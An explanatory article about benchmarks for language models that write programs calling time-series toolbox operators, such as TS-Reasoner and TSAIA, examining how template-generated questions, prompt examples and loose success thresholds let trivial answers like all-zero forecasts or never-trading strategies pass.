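# Evaluating language models that compose domain toolkits into executable programs: how answers are scored and where grading misleads

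## How a language model turns a question into a program of toolbox operators

Some computer systems answer technical questions by combining a set of expert functions with a large language model, such as GPT-4o, that has learned to produce text and code. The model writes a short program that calls the functions, and a computer runs the program to calculate the answer. An engineer at a power company can ask in plain English for a load forecast that stays under a given limit, and a climate analyst can ask which hours in a temperature record were abnormal. Neither has to know which statistical model suits the job or how to call it.

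An operator is a ready-made function with a fixed interface that performs one expert step, such as forecasting or setting a threshold. A system's operators make up its toolbox. The planner is the language model that reads the question and writes the program, and the executor is the software that runs it and returns a result or an error message. Researchers test such a system with a benchmark, a collection of questions with rules for marking the answers. The benchmark's grading code, called the evaluator, has access to the true answer.

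Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TS-Reasoner*, describe a system of this kind for time series, that is, for measurements taken at successive times. The group, at the University of Southern California, first posted the work in 2024, and *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published it in March 2026. (A different system with the same name, which *TS-Reasoner* (2025) introduced in October 2025, trains a time series model and a language model to work together.)

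### One question, four lines of code

The prompt for TS-Reasoner's planner includes a worked example. A user has 219 hours of temperature readings and wants to know whether they contain extreme weather, and at which hours. The answer must be an array of 0s and 1s, where 1 marks an anomalous hour. The user also supplies a second set of readings that contains no anomalies. With the variable names spelled out, the program looks like this:

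```
normal_scores = AnomalDetOP(data=normal_readings)
threshold = calibrateThreshOP(data=normal_scores)
test_scores = AnomalDetOP(data=test_readings)
final_result = convertBinaryOP(data=test_scores, threshold=threshold)
```

The program begins with the normal readings. AnomalDetOP passes them to MOMENT, a general-purpose time series model that reconstructs the series. Each hour's score reflects how far the reconstruction is from the actual reading, so unfamiliar patterns get higher scores.

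Next, calibrateThreshOP calculates the score above which an hour counts as anomalous. It treats the scores from normal hours as a bell curve and returns the point three standard deviations above the mean. If those scores average 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.05, the threshold is 0.20 + 3 × 0.05 = 0.35. If the scores did follow a bell curve, only about one normal hour in 740 would exceed the threshold, or roughly 0.3 false alarms in 219 hours. Reconstruction errors cannot fall below zero and often have a long upper tail, so the real rate may well be higher.

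The third line scores the 219 test hours by the same method, and the last line compares each score with the threshold. An hour with a score of 0.41 becomes a 1 and an hour with 0.30 becomes a 0. (Ye, Yang and colleagues call this last operator thToBinaryOP in their operator list.)

Each line is easy to get wrong. If the planner omits the first line, Python stops at the second because `normal_scores` does not exist. The executor returns the error, and the planner can rewrite the program. The outcome is worse if the planner gives the calibrator the raw normal readings in place of the missing scores. Readings that average 15 degrees with a standard deviation of 4 produce a threshold of 27. The program runs to the end but labels all 219 hours normal, because reconstruction errors of 0.2 or 0.4 are far below that threshold.

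Without the calibration line, the planner needs another way to set the cutoff. The conversion operator also accepts a percentile, so the planner could mark the top 5 percent of scores. That would mark 11 hours as anomalous in any series of this length, even one with only ordinary weather. Calibrating on the test scores can fail just as badly. Suppose 30 of the 219 hours belong to a heatwave and score 1.0 each, while the other 189 have the normal scores above. The heatwave raises the mean to 0.31 and the standard deviation to 0.28. The threshold rises to about 1.15, which is above every score in the series, so the program misses the heatwave.

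If the planner leaves out the third line, the conversion has no test scores to work on. The conversion labels the wrong series if it receives the normal scores instead, and it flags every hour if it receives raw temperatures of around 15 degrees, which all exceed the threshold of 0.35. If the planner leaves out the conversion, the user receives 219 decimals instead of 0s and 1s.

The crash is the least harmful of these failures because the executor catches it. Most of the other faulty programs return an array of 0s and 1s of the right length, which is the same format as the correct program's output.

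### What the evaluator computes

The executor passes the final array to the evaluator. The evaluator checks the format and any conditions in the question, then measures how close the answer is to the truth, using a measure that depends on the task.

For anomaly labels it is usually the F1 score, which combines two proportions. Take a series of ten hours, four of them truly anomalous, and a program that flags five hours, three of them correctly. Precision is the share of flagged hours that are truly anomalous, here 3/5 = 0.60. Recall is the share of anomalous hours that the program flagged, here 3/4 = 0.75. The F1 score is their harmonic mean:

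F1 = 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75) = 0.67

A perfect answer scores 1, and flagging none of the ten hours scores 0. Flagging all ten scores 0.57, which is not far below the score of the program that did some analysis.

Ye, Yang and colleagues print an evaluation for a 282-hour version of the weather question, with precision 1.0, recall 0.9965, F1 score 0.9982 and accuracy 0.9965. That accuracy means one mistake in 282 hours. With perfect precision, a recall of 0.9965 then requires all 282 hours to belong to one class. But the nine visible entries of the output array printed beside these scores are six 0s and three 1s, which would mean at least three mistakes. The example therefore shows what an evaluation looks like, but it cannot come from a single run.

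Accuracy is the share of labels that match the truth. In the ten-hour series, the program raises two false alarms and misses one anomaly, so it labels seven hours correctly and its accuracy is 0.70. Labeling every hour 0 would give an accuracy of 0.60. TS-Reasoner's evaluator uses accuracy for causal discovery, where the program must determine which variables help to predict which others. In one example with five business variables, such as marketing spend and market share, the answer is a grid of 25 cells. The program fills in 19 correctly, for an accuracy of 0.76. Five of the 25 cells pair a variable with itself and are 0 in both the answer and the truth. On the 20 cells that require a decision, the program is right 14 times, for an accuracy of 0.70. A grid of all 0s would match the truth in 17 of the 25 cells, for an accuracy of 0.68.

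Mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) scores a forecast by its distance from the true values. It divides the size of the error at each time step by the true value, then averages the results. If the true loads are 100, 200 and 400 megawatts and the forecast is 110, 190 and 400, the relative errors are 0.10, 0.05 and 0, and the MAPE is 0.05. A perfect forecast scores 0, and there is no upper limit. MAPE is undefined if any true value is zero, as solar output is at night. Otherwise, a forecast of zero at every step always has a MAPE of 1.

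### TS-Reasoner's toolbox and planner

Ye, Yang and colleagues sort the toolbox's 57 operators into four groups and name 33 of the operators. Time series model operators wrap forecasters and anomaly detectors, from the classical statistical method ARIMA to large pretrained models such as Chronos. Numerical operators calculate trends, periods and volatility, test for statistical properties, and handle data-processing steps such as joining two tables. Retrieval operators fetch weather records or electricity data from outside services. The last group contains only RefGenOP, which takes a description in English and returns a Python function written by a language model.

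The main experiments use GPT-4o as the planner, without retraining it. The model learns the task from its prompt, a method called in-context learning. The prompt contains definitions of the operators, example questions with their programs, and the new question. It is 2,647 tokens long (tokens are the word fragments in which language models process text), while the planner's output averages 63 tokens a turn. The instructions forbid custom Python outside the toolbox.

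RefGenOP reintroduces custom code in a controlled way, because toolbox designers can't prepare an operator for every condition a user might set. In one example, a user has 97 minutes of electricity load data, wants a forecast for the next 18 minutes, and needs the load to vary by no more than 2,172.70 megawatts. The planner's program fetches past and future temperatures, joins the past ones to the load data and runs a forecaster called TimeGPT. RefGenOP then writes a function that adjusts a forecast to meet the limit, and ApplyOP applies it.

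Ye, Yang and colleagues tested what these parts contribute by removing them. They report the success rate (the share of questions whose answers pass the benchmark's test) and the average MAPE of the passing answers. The results below are for load forecasts without covariates, meaning the user supplies no companion data such as weather.

| System | Success rate | Average MAPE |
|---|---|---|
| Full TS-Reasoner | 92.5% | 0.1031 |
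| Without the custom-code operator | 65.0% | 0.1038 |
| Without the retrieval operators | 98.75% | 0.1503 |
| GPT-4o writing free code, no special operators | 73.8% | 0.2220 |

(For the last comparison the accompanying text names the task with covariates, but the figures match the paper's main results for the task without them.)

Without custom code, far fewer forecasts pass, but those that do are about as accurate as before. The success rate falls most for limits on how fast the load may change from one step to the next, from 85% to 15%. Without retrieval, the forecasts are clearly less accurate but more of them pass, so a reader who saw only the success rates would conclude that weather data makes the system worse.

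The choice of planner mattered much less. Replacing GPT-4o with Llama 3.1 70B, a smaller open model, lowered the average success rate across all tasks from 94.8% to 94.3%. The researchers reasonably take this as a sign of robustness. It also means that the success rate measures the planner and toolbox together, and may be a poor measure of how well the planner reasons.

### Where the design came from

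By 2022, language models were already writing programs and leaving the calculation to a computer. In *PAL*, Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022) had Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, answer school word problems with Python programs. If Olivia has $23 and buys five bagels at $3 each, the model writes the multiplication and subtraction, and the Python interpreter calculates the $8 she has left. On GSM8K, a well-known set of such problems, this method solved 72.0%, against 65.6% when the same model reasoned in prose. When the researchers replaced one number in each question with a random integer of up to seven digits, the program method still solved 61.2%, while prose reasoning fell to 23.1%. In 16 of 25 cases they examined, the prose was almost the same for the small and large numbers, so the model's errors were mostly in the arithmetic rather than the reasoning.

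In *Visual Programming*, Gupta and Kembhavi (2022) applied the idea to images with VisProg, whose programs look much like TS-Reasoner's. VisProg has 20 modules, including an object locator, a face detector and a cropping routine. Each line of a program calls one module and stores the output under a name that later lines can use. GPT-3 learns the format from pairs of instructions and handwritten programs, then writes the new program without seeing the image. The approach remains in use. In *Enhancing Visual Programming for Visual Reasoning via Probabilistic Graphs* (2025), DeepSeek-V3 writes the VisProg programs.

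*ViperGPT* (Surís, Menon and Vondrick, 2023) dropped the restriction to one module call per line. Codex receives the names, inputs and descriptions of a set of vision functions, but not their code, and writes Python that calls them and can include loops, conditions and arithmetic. In one example, a photograph shows two children and eight muffins, and the question is how many muffins each child can have for it to be fair. The program finds the muffins and the children, then divides the number of muffins by the number of children.

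In these systems the model normally wrote its whole program before seeing any result. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents*, proposed CodeAct, in which a model writes some Python, receives the output or error message, and then writes more. They compared it with a common alternative in which the model calls tools using JSON, a plain-text format for structured data. Each JSON call names one tool and its arguments, and their instructions allowed only one call at a time. On 82 tasks that typically needed several tools, the strongest model they tested, a version of GPT-4, succeeded on 74.4% with Python and 52.4% with JSON. It took an average of 5.5 turns with Python and 7.6 with JSON.

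For the weather question, a model using JSON calls would request the normal scores, wait for the result, request a threshold, and so on through four exchanges. With free code, it could import a standard statistics library and write its own detector with any threshold rule it chose. With fixed operators, it writes all four lines at once and decides only which operators to call, in what order and with what arguments. The toolbox designer has already chosen the rule of three standard deviations, so the model cannot invent a bad rule, but it also cannot change this one when the scores do not fit a bell curve.

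### TSAIA and the question for the grading

The same group built a broader benchmark, TSAIA (Time Series Artificial Intelligence Assistant), described in *When LLM Meets Time Series* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2025). Its 1,054 questions cover 33 types of task, which the group drew from more than 20 publications. Software generates the questions by filling in templates. Tasks include forecasting under operating limits, detecting anomalies in weather, heart signals or building energy use, and finding causal links. The financial questions range from calculating an investment's risk to designing a trading strategy, and some are multiple choice.

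The researchers ran eight models on TSAIA, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek's reasoning model. All eight date from 2024 or early 2025, so their scores are useful as evidence about the grading but don't show what current models can do. Each model used CodeAct to write free-form Python, with up to six turns per question. TSAIA scores therefore measure how models perform without TS-Reasoner's toolbox. TS-Reasoner's results come from a separate set of about 500 questions, built in much the same way.

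Free code was weak at the calibration step that the four-line program handles. GPT-4o passed 24% of TSAIA's extreme weather questions that supplied anomaly-free readings, and its most common failure on tasks of this kind was to return an array of all 0s. It passed 87% of a related set of weather questions that stated the share of anomalous hours and so required no calibration.

TS-Reasoner passed 78% of its own weather questions with anomaly-free readings, and its passing answers had an average F1 score of 0.92. The planner had the four-line program in its prompt as an example to copy, so the 22% failure rate may be due more to the detector or the three-standard-deviation rule than to bad plans.

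A flawed program can also score well, because the evaluator receives only the final array. Suppose a 219-hour series contains exactly 11 anomalous hours, and they have the 11 highest scores. A planner that skips calibration and marks the top 5 percent of hours as anomalous gets an F1 score of 1, but it would also mark 11 hours in a series of the same length with no anomalies. Graders have to determine whether a high score shows that the analysis was sound or only that the output happened to match.

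## Questions generated from templates

The meaning of a high score depends partly on how much the questions vary. The questions in TSAIA and in TS-Reasoner's own test set come from templates, which are questions with blanks for the data, lengths and limits.

### From a data file to a question

Three graduate students wrote TSAIA's templates by hand, as Ye and colleagues describe. A generator then produces each question in five steps. The table below shows these steps for an electricity question from TS-Reasoner's test set, which uses templates of the same kind. The question comes from *Domain-Oriented Time Series Inference Agents for Reasoning and Automated Analysis* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2024), an early version of the TS-Reasoner paper.

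| Step | What the generator chooses | In this question |
|---|---|---|
| Task type | A type from the library | Forecast load within an operating limit, using companion data |
| Data source | A data file | Load and weather readings, minute by minute |
| Parameters | Lengths and variables | 108 past minutes, 68 future minutes; dew point, humidity and the sun's angle |
| Added constraint | A condition and its value | Load must stay above 0.70 megawatts |
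| True answer | What the evaluator will compare with | The next 68 recorded loads |

The template's fixed sentences around these blanks contain instructions for the planner to consider how the companion variables influence the load, make the forecast as accurate as possible and adjust it to the condition. The condition can be a maximum load, a minimum load, a limit on the change from one step to the next, or a limit on the variation over the whole forecast.

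The constraint is easy to get wrong. If the true load will peak at 700 megawatts and the question generator draws a ceiling of 690, a perfect forecast would violate the constraint. The generator can prevent this by using the future values to set the ceiling, but then the ceiling gives the planner information about the answer.

The causal questions contain a hint of this kind. One question, about advertising spend, sales, economic factors and customer sentiment, states that 41.66666666666667% of the variable pairs have a relationship. Four variables form 12 ordered pairs, and 5/12 is 41.67%, so the hint reveals the exact number of links in the true answer, which an expert might only be able to estimate. A program then only has to rank the 12 pairs by the strength of their statistical connection and keep the top five.

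### Where the true answers come from

The generator takes some answers directly from the data. Forecasting answers are the recorded values that follow the history, and anomaly detection answers are the labels in the dataset.

The generator calculates other answers with a formula. One example is maximum drawdown, an investment's largest fall from a peak. If a price goes from 100 to 120, then to 90 and back to 110, the maximum drawdown is (120 − 90)/120, or 25%. In the multiple-choice questions about portfolios, the generator calculates the relevant measure for every option and marks the best one as correct. It puts that option under a random letter, so a model can't gain by favoring one position.

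The result of a formula can depend on which convention is used. For example, daily price changes with a standard deviation of 1.26% give an annual volatility of 20% using 252 trading days in the year and 24% using 365 calendar days. A competent solver could use either convention, so a fair question has to specify one.

A question that asks for a trading strategy has no single correct answer, because many strategies can make money. TSAIA therefore uses an evaluation function that runs a backtest, which applies the model's buy and sell signals to prices the model has not seen and calculates the gain or loss. A strategy that buys at 50 and sells at 55 earns 10%, whether good analysis or a lucky guess produced the signals.

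For causal discovery, the true answer instead exists before the data. Ye and colleagues prompted a language model to write code that generates artificial time series from a given grid of causes and effects, with delays, trends, seasonal patterns and noise. The causal links are therefore known with certainty, as they almost never are in real business data. How closely the series resemble real data depends on the code.

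### What templates make possible

TSAIA has about 32 questions per task type but could have far more, because its 66 energy files with companion data average more than 870,000 time steps each, and every starting point gives a different question. If the published questions leak into a model's training data, the researchers can draw new ones. The evaluator can grade all of them without a human marker, because each question comes with its true answer or a function that scores the response.

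However, newly generated questions can still use old data. TSAIA's stock prices end in September 2024, and most of its other series come from public archives. If a forecasting model was trained on those archives, its training data may include the values it is supposed to predict, even when a new question uses a different part of the same file.

### A solved example next to the test question

The published prompt for TS-Reasoner's planner contains the 219-hour weather question and its four-line program. The test question that follows is the same, including the variable names, except that the series covers 202 hours. The length doesn't appear in the program, so the planner can copy all four lines unchanged and get the right answer. The prompt also includes an instruction to follow the examples.

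Working this way can be practical, since a company that gets the same few questions every week would want a system that recognizes them and runs an expert's program. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that TS-Reasoner depends in part on its handwritten examples. But if the planner is copying those examples, TS-Reasoner's success rate on these weather questions is weak evidence that the planner could have devised the program itself. Copying would also help explain why the much smaller Llama 3.1 70B did about as well as GPT-4o as the planner.

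The competing models do not seem to have had the same help. The description of their prompts in the TS-Reasoner experiments lists the question, the variable names and the required output format, but no solved examples. Ye and colleagues reproduce the whole system prompt for TSAIA, and its only sample code prints "Hello World!".

The gap between TS-Reasoner and GPT-4o writing free code therefore reflects the benefits of both the toolbox and a worked solution. The experiment that removed the operators can't separate the two benefits, because an operator program is of little use to a model without the operators. A fairer comparison would give the free-code models a Python version of the calibration program or remove the weather example from the planner's prompt.

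One of the paper's tests of generalization has a similar limitation. The test replaces the percentage of related pairs in the causal questions with qualitative knowledge about the direction of influence. TS-Reasoner passed every question, while the other systems passed 66% to 76%, and its average accuracy was 0.74, compared with 0.66 to 0.68 for the others. But the researchers had added a solved example of the new question type to TS-Reasoner's prompt. The result shows that the system is easy to extend, which is useful, but it doesn't test whether the system can work out an unfamiliar analysis. Only the stock-volatility test was run without a solved example.

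Changing the numbers in a question can be a demanding test in other settings. When Gao and colleagues put larger numbers into school word problems, models that calculated in prose did much worse. For *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and produced 50 versions of each. Accuracy varied between versions, and it fell more when the numbers changed than when the names did. It fell much further when they added a clause that sounded relevant but didn't affect the answer.

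The models in those tests had to work with the new numbers themselves, but TS-Reasoner's planner passes the data to the operators by variable name and never handles the temperatures. New temperature data therefore tests the anomaly detector and the threshold rule and leaves the planner's task unchanged.

### The paraphrase test

Ye and colleagues also gave TS-Reasoner reworded versions of its questions. The table shows average success rates for the three groups of forecasting questions. The paper does not give the counts, so they are inferred from the rates, which fit 18 to 20 questions for each type of constraint.

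| Forecasting group | Original wording | Paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| With companion data | 98.6% (74 of 75) | 95.9% (72 of 75) |
| Without companion data | 92.5% (74 of 80) | 92.5% (74 of 80) |
| Several grids at once | 95.0% (76 of 80) | 91.3% (73 of 80) |

The net loss is five questions out of 235, and the researchers ran each version once. This is good evidence that the planner does not need the template's exact wording, which matters because users will phrase their requests differently. However, the paper notes that paraphrases occasionally led to programs that crashed.

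The success rate can stay the same even when the answers change. For limits on step-to-step change without companion data, 17 of 20 forecasts passed with either wording, but the average MAPE of the passing forecasts fell from 0.119 to 0.076, so at least some forecasts must have changed. For maximum load with companion data, one fewer question passed after paraphrasing, and the average MAPE improved from 0.062 to 0.047. If the other 18 forecasts stayed the same, the lost one had a MAPE of about 0.34, and the average improved only because that poor forecast was no longer included.

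The test controls only for wording. A paraphrased weather question still needs the weather program, and a paraphrased load question still needs a forecast and an adjustment. A planner that sorts questions into a few families and retrieves the matching program would do well on both the original and the paraphrased questions.

Some of the paraphrases are also faulty. One describes a temperature series that spans "8.72 days (824 hours)" and has 253 data points. These figures are inconsistent, since 8.72 days is 209 hours, 824 hours is about 34 days, and 253 hourly readings cover ten and a half days. The paraphrase also treats the anomaly rate as something to be stored, although questions of this type supply it. The paper rates the question's ambiguity as low.

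A careful analyst would ask the user which length was right. The planner can ignore the contradiction, because the program for this family marks a given share of the readings as anomalous and never uses the length. Passing this question suggests that the planner recognized the family, but it may not have understood the text at all.

Other paraphrases could cause the evaluator to reject a good answer. One asks for wind power to stay above "approximately 0.01 MW". If the original limit was 0.0104 MW and the evaluator still uses it, a forecast with a minimum of 0.0102 MW would fail even though it does what the user asked.

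### Templates written by a language model

More templates would mean more variety, but experts' time is expensive. *TimeSeriesExamAgent* (Gwiazda, Cai and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses language models to write templates for multiple-choice questions about real data such as heart recordings, share prices and weather. GPT-4o proposes concepts to test, and Claude Sonnet 4 writes a Python function for each template. The function contains the question and the answer options, selects suitable time series and calculates the correct option. Each accepted template costs about nine cents.

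The software first runs each template three times to see whether it works. GPT-4o then judges whether the question is relevant and unambiguous, and whether answering it requires the time series. Finally, GPT-4o and the weaker GPT-4o mini each answer three sample questions, and the system discards the template if the weaker model does better.

On the first attempt, 71.5% of templates passed, 9.9% crashed, 17.8% favored the weaker model, and the GPT-4o judge rejected 0.8%. After one round of rewriting, the share that crashed fell to 0.8%, but 19.3% still favored the weaker model.

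Gwiazda and colleagues treat that last group as poorly calibrated questions, but chance could produce many of them. If a template is sound, and the stronger model answers 55% of its questions correctly while the weaker one answers 45%, the weaker model will still score higher about 26% of the time on three questions each, assuming independent results. The observed rates of 18% and 19% are lower than that, so the system may be discarding many usable templates.

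None of the checks establishes that the marked answer is correct. The researchers deliberately limited the GPT-4o judge to relevance and clarity, so that its own reasoning errors would not influence the exam. An example template in their appendix shows the risk. It asks whether a share price has strong momentum, shows weakness, gives mixed signals or has no clear trend. The function decides by calculating a strength score:

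score = 0.4 × (share of days in the main direction) + 0.3 × (average run length ÷ 5) + 0.3 × (10 × total return)

It caps the last two brackets at 1. "Strong momentum" requires a score of at least 0.7 and a run of at least five days in the same direction. None of these rules appear in the question.

A share that repeatedly rises 1% a day for four days and falls 1% on the fifth gains 81% over 100 days. Eighty percent of its days are in the main direction and its average run is 2.5 days, so its trend-strength score is 0.32 + 0.15 + 0.30 = 0.77. But its longest run is only four days, so it misses the condition for strong momentum. It doesn't meet the function's other conditions either, so the function returns its last option, a sideways market with no clear trend. A series can only get that label if its trend-strength score is 0.7 or higher. A model that correctly reports a strong upward trend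 would lose the point.

The check that a question needs the time series addresses a known problem. *TS-Agent* (2025) cites work by Merrill and colleagues in which language models sometimes achieved high accuracy with the series removed. Asking GPT-4o whether the data are necessary takes less work than trying the questions without the data, but is less convincing. TSAIA's forecasting and anomaly questions are less likely to have this problem because their text gives little clue to the 68 values or 202 labels in the answer.

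Gwiazda and colleagues also measured how much practice with a type of question can help. They trained a small model on their exams and tested it on 12,000 questions about heart recordings from a different benchmark. Its accuracy was 21.8% before training, 47.0% after training on heart questions, and 39.7% after training on only finance and weather questions. Part of the gain came from the model formatting more of its answers properly. Among properly formatted answers, accuracy rose from 34.6% to 49.7% with the heart exams and to 42.3% with the unrelated exams, so training on unrelated subjects was enough to produce about half of the improvement. Although the experiment used training rather than examples in a prompt, it is another reason to give all the systems in a comparison the same exposure to the questions.

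### Generating the analysis before the words

A benchmark can also vary the analysis itself. In *TimeSage-MT*, Kong, Yao and colleagues (2026) built 240 tasks in which a user and a system discuss a dataset over several turns. Their software selects a series, measures properties such as seasonality and missing values, and uses these to determine which analyses are feasible. It then builds a graph of three to ten steps, showing their order and the results each step needs from earlier ones. Claude Opus 4.6 writes the conversation only after the graph is complete.

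The correct answers come from reference code that runs on the data, so an error in the dialogue can't change them. The software applies 46 automatic checks, a language model looks for inconsistencies, and human reviewers inspect each task. The researchers also flag data sources that appear in the training data of time series models, which helps identify cases where a model may have trained on the "future" values it has to predict.

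In 40 of the tasks, the user makes a plausible but misleading suggestion, and a good answer has to challenge it with evidence. Copying a solved program won't help much with that. This approach makes the benchmark smaller and requires a lot more reviewing. TSAIA's templates contain no misleading suggestions, since their hints about anomaly rates and causal links are correct by design. GISAgentBench, a benchmark for map analysis, instead starts from practitioners' questions.

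### Holding out whole program structures

To test whether a planner can compose an analysis, a benchmark has to include questions whose program structure does not appear in the prompt or any training examples. A program's structure is its set of operators and how their outputs feed into one another, ignoring variable names and values. For example, the 219-hour and 202-hour weather programs have the same structure.

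Finegan-Dollak and colleagues found the same problem in research on database questions. In *Improving Text-to-SQL Evaluation Methodology* (2018), they reported that the usual test sets repeated many queries from the training sets with different names and numbers. They proposed putting all queries with the same pattern in either the training set or the test set. They also tried a simple system that chose a known pattern and filled in its blanks. It was competitive on some of the usual splits, even though it could never produce a new pattern. A planner that copies known patterns would also be a good baseline for TS-Reasoner.

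TS-Reasoner's roughly 500 questions may involve only about six structures: one for each of the three forecasting groups, two for weather and one for causal discovery. The four load conditions mainly change the English description that the planner gives to RefGenOP. If the 500 questions were independent, a success rate of 83% would have a standard error of 1.7 percentage points. But if the planner solves either all or none of the questions with a given structure, and the six structures are equally common, solving one more structure would raise the score by 17 points. For measuring composition, 30 structures with ten questions each would be much more informative than six with 50 each.

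The new structures should use operators that the examples already cover, so that a failure points to the combination rather than to an unfamiliar tool. Suppose the prompt contains the weather program and a load forecasting program. A test question could supply recent load readings and a sample from ordinary days, and ask for a forecast that stays below the ordinary average plus three standard deviations. If ordinary load averages 600 megawatts with a standard deviation of 30, the forecast must stay below 690 megawatts.

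The right program passes the ordinary load directly to calibrateThreshOP, makes the forecast and has RefGenOP write a function that caps the forecast at 690. Giving raw readings to the calibrator is correct here but was a mistake in the weather program, so the planner has to work from what the operator does. The generator can still fill in the template, calculate the ceiling and retrieve the true loads automatically.

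Such a question would also need a strict success test. A planner that copied the weather program would calibrate on anomaly scores and might get a ceiling of 0.35 megawatts. A forecast capped at that level stays well below 690, and its MAPE against a true load of 600 is 0.9994. TSAIA accepts forecasts with a MAPE below 1, so this forecast would pass.

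## What counts as a successful answer

TSAIA accepts a load forecast with a MAPE of 0.9994 because its accuracy limit is meant only to exclude the worst answers. The limit is one condition of the success test, which an answer must pass to count toward the success rate. The evaluator applies the test in three stages.

The evaluator first checks that the output has the right type and size, so an answer with 67 values fails if the question covers 68 minutes. It then checks whether the answer stays within any limit set in the question and uses any background knowledge the question supplies. Finally, it compares the answer with the ground truth and rejects it if the quality is below a minimum. It returns a status of 1 or 0, with a message and the quality scores.

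Ye and colleagues set these conditions for TSAIA:

| Task | Structure and constraints | Minimum quality |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting under a limit | Right shape; forecast respects the limit | MAPE below 1 |
| Anomaly detection with normal samples | 0s and 1s, right length | F1 score above 0 |
| Causal discovery | Grid of 0s and 1s, right shape; uses the supplied knowledge | None |
| Financial measures | A single number | Absolute error below 0.05 |
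| Trading strategy | Signals of the right length | No loss in the backtest |

The minimums are meant to exclude trivial answers, which require no analysis. Ye and colleagues, for example, count all-zero anomaly labels as failures even when the format is correct. Evaluators can test other trivial answers against each condition in the same way.

### Anomaly labels and causal grids

An array of all 0s has an F1 score of 0 and fails. GPT-4o gave many all-zero answers on TSAIA, and Ye and colleagues often saw them from the competing models in the TS-Reasoner experiments. Without this rule, many of those answers would have counted as successes.

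A program that labels every hour 1, or anomalous, would pass on every series that contains at least one anomaly. If 11 of 219 hours are anomalous, its recall is 1, its precision is 11/219 = 0.05, and its F1 score is 0.096. Its success rate on such series would be 100%, compared with 78% for TS-Reasoner on its own weather questions and 62% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model on TSAIA's version. Only the average F1 score would show that the program's labels are poor.

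Some very poor answers passed. On heart signals, Gemini 2.0 succeeded on 10% of questions with an average F1 score of 0.01. A model would earn that score by labeling every reading abnormal when only one in 200 was, or by finding only one of 200 abnormal readings with no false alarms.

The rule could also reject a correct answer. The weather questions ask whether there are anomalies and where they are "if present". If a series has none, the right answer is all 0s, but the usual convention sets the F1 score to 0 in that case.

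Grading for causal discovery sets no minimum accuracy, so a program can pass by placing the stated number of links at random. In the question about advertising and sales, which has five links among 12 pairs, random placement on average gets about two links right and labels 51% of the pairs correctly.

Accuracy can overstate how well a model did, as in a solution that Ye and colleagues print for TSAIA. DeepSeek's reasoning model was given five variables and the hint that 20% of the pairs were related, which means four of the 20 pairs. It passed with an accuracy of 0.84, or 21 of 25 cells correct. If the true grid has four links, as the hint implies, the model found two of them, missed two and added two false ones. Placing four links at random would give an average accuracy of 0.74, because the five cells that pair a variable with itself are always right and most of the others are 0.

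### The all-zero forecast

A forecast of zero at every step has a MAPE of exactly 1 and stays under any maximum load. Because it never changes, it also meets limits on variability and on ramp rate (the change from one step to the next), as long as the evaluator measures changes only within the forecast. If the evaluator also counted the drop from the last recorded load to zero, the forecast would break most ramp-rate limits. Otherwise, it fails only when the question sets a minimum load.

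Gemini 2.0's results on TSAIA's multi-grid questions, which ask for forecasts for several electricity grids at once, fit this pattern:

| Limit in the question | Does a zero forecast respect it? | Success rate | Average MAPE (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum load | Yes | 47% | 0.34 (0.39) |
| Minimum load | No | 18% | 0.01 (0.01) |
| Ramp rate | Yes | 29% | 1.00 (0.00) |
| Variability | Yes | 35% | 0.90 (0.23) |

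The success rates fit 17 questions per limit, so five ramp-rate forecasts passed, all with a MAPE of about 1.00, which is what a forecast of all zeros would score. Real attempts at forecasting are unlikely to have such similar errors. Six variability forecasts passed, and five with a MAPE of 1.00 plus one of 0.38 would give the reported average and spread. Few forecasts passed the limits that a zero forecast would fail, but those that did were excellent.

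This is an inference from averages, and other explanations are possible. For example, a forecast in the wrong units, thousands of times too small, would also have a MAPE that rounds to 1.00. Whether a forecast of exactly zero passes depends on how the benchmark treats a MAPE of exactly 1. TSAIA's stated condition is a MAPE below 1, which would exclude that forecast but admit one slightly above zero. In the TS-Reasoner paper, Ye and colleagues count a forecast as a failure only if its MAPE exceeds 1, so exact zeros would pass. Running TSAIA's public evaluation code on an array of zeros would show whether that benchmark accepts them.

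In an even clearer case from the TS-Reasoner results, a DeepSeek model writing free code passed 11 of 20 multi-grid variability questions, with an average MAPE of 0.9093 and a standard deviation of 0.29. No passing forecast can have a MAPE above 1. For values between 0 and 1 with this average, 0.29 is about the largest standard deviation possible, so nearly all 11 values must be close to either 0 or 1. Ten forecasts with a MAPE of 1 and one with a MAPE of 0.002 would reproduce both figures.

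If that reading is right, a stricter limit would cut the DeepSeek model's success rate on these questions from 55% to 5%. TS-Reasoner, the researchers' own system, passed all 20 with an average MAPE of 0.175, so the loose limit understated its advantage.

A minimum-load question has a different trivial answer. The program can copy the limit from the question and forecast a constant load just above it. For example, one question requires the load to stay above 0.70 megawatts. If the true load is around 0.88, a flat forecast just above 0.70 respects the limit and has a MAPE of about 0.20.

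The MAPE limit can also reject good forecasts when the true values come close to zero. Suppose wind output is 0.01, 1, 2 and 3 megawatts, and a forecast gives 0.06, 1, 2 and 3. The only error is 0.05 megawatts at the first step, but that is five times the true value, so the MAPE is 5/4 = 1.25 and the forecast fails. A forecast of zero throughout would score better, at 1.00.

### Never trading

A trading strategy passes if it loses no money in the backtest. A program that never trades keeps everything in cash and loses nothing, so it should pass every question. Llama 3.1 has by far the highest success rate of the eight models. The table compares it with the next two and with GPT-4o, which had the highest average return.

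| Model | Success rate | Average cumulative return | Average maximum drawdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 96% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Codestral | 63% | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62% | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 0.13 | 0.05 |

The most likely explanation is that Llama 3.1 almost never traded. The averages cover only passing strategies, none of which lost money, so losses cannot have canceled out gains. An average return that rounds to 0.00 is below 0.5%, so if Llama 3.1's strategies had gained 9% whenever they traded, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet's passing strategies did on average, fewer than 6% of its passing answers could have involved trading. The drawdown of 0.00 also fits, since a stock rarely goes more than a few days without falling below an earlier peak.

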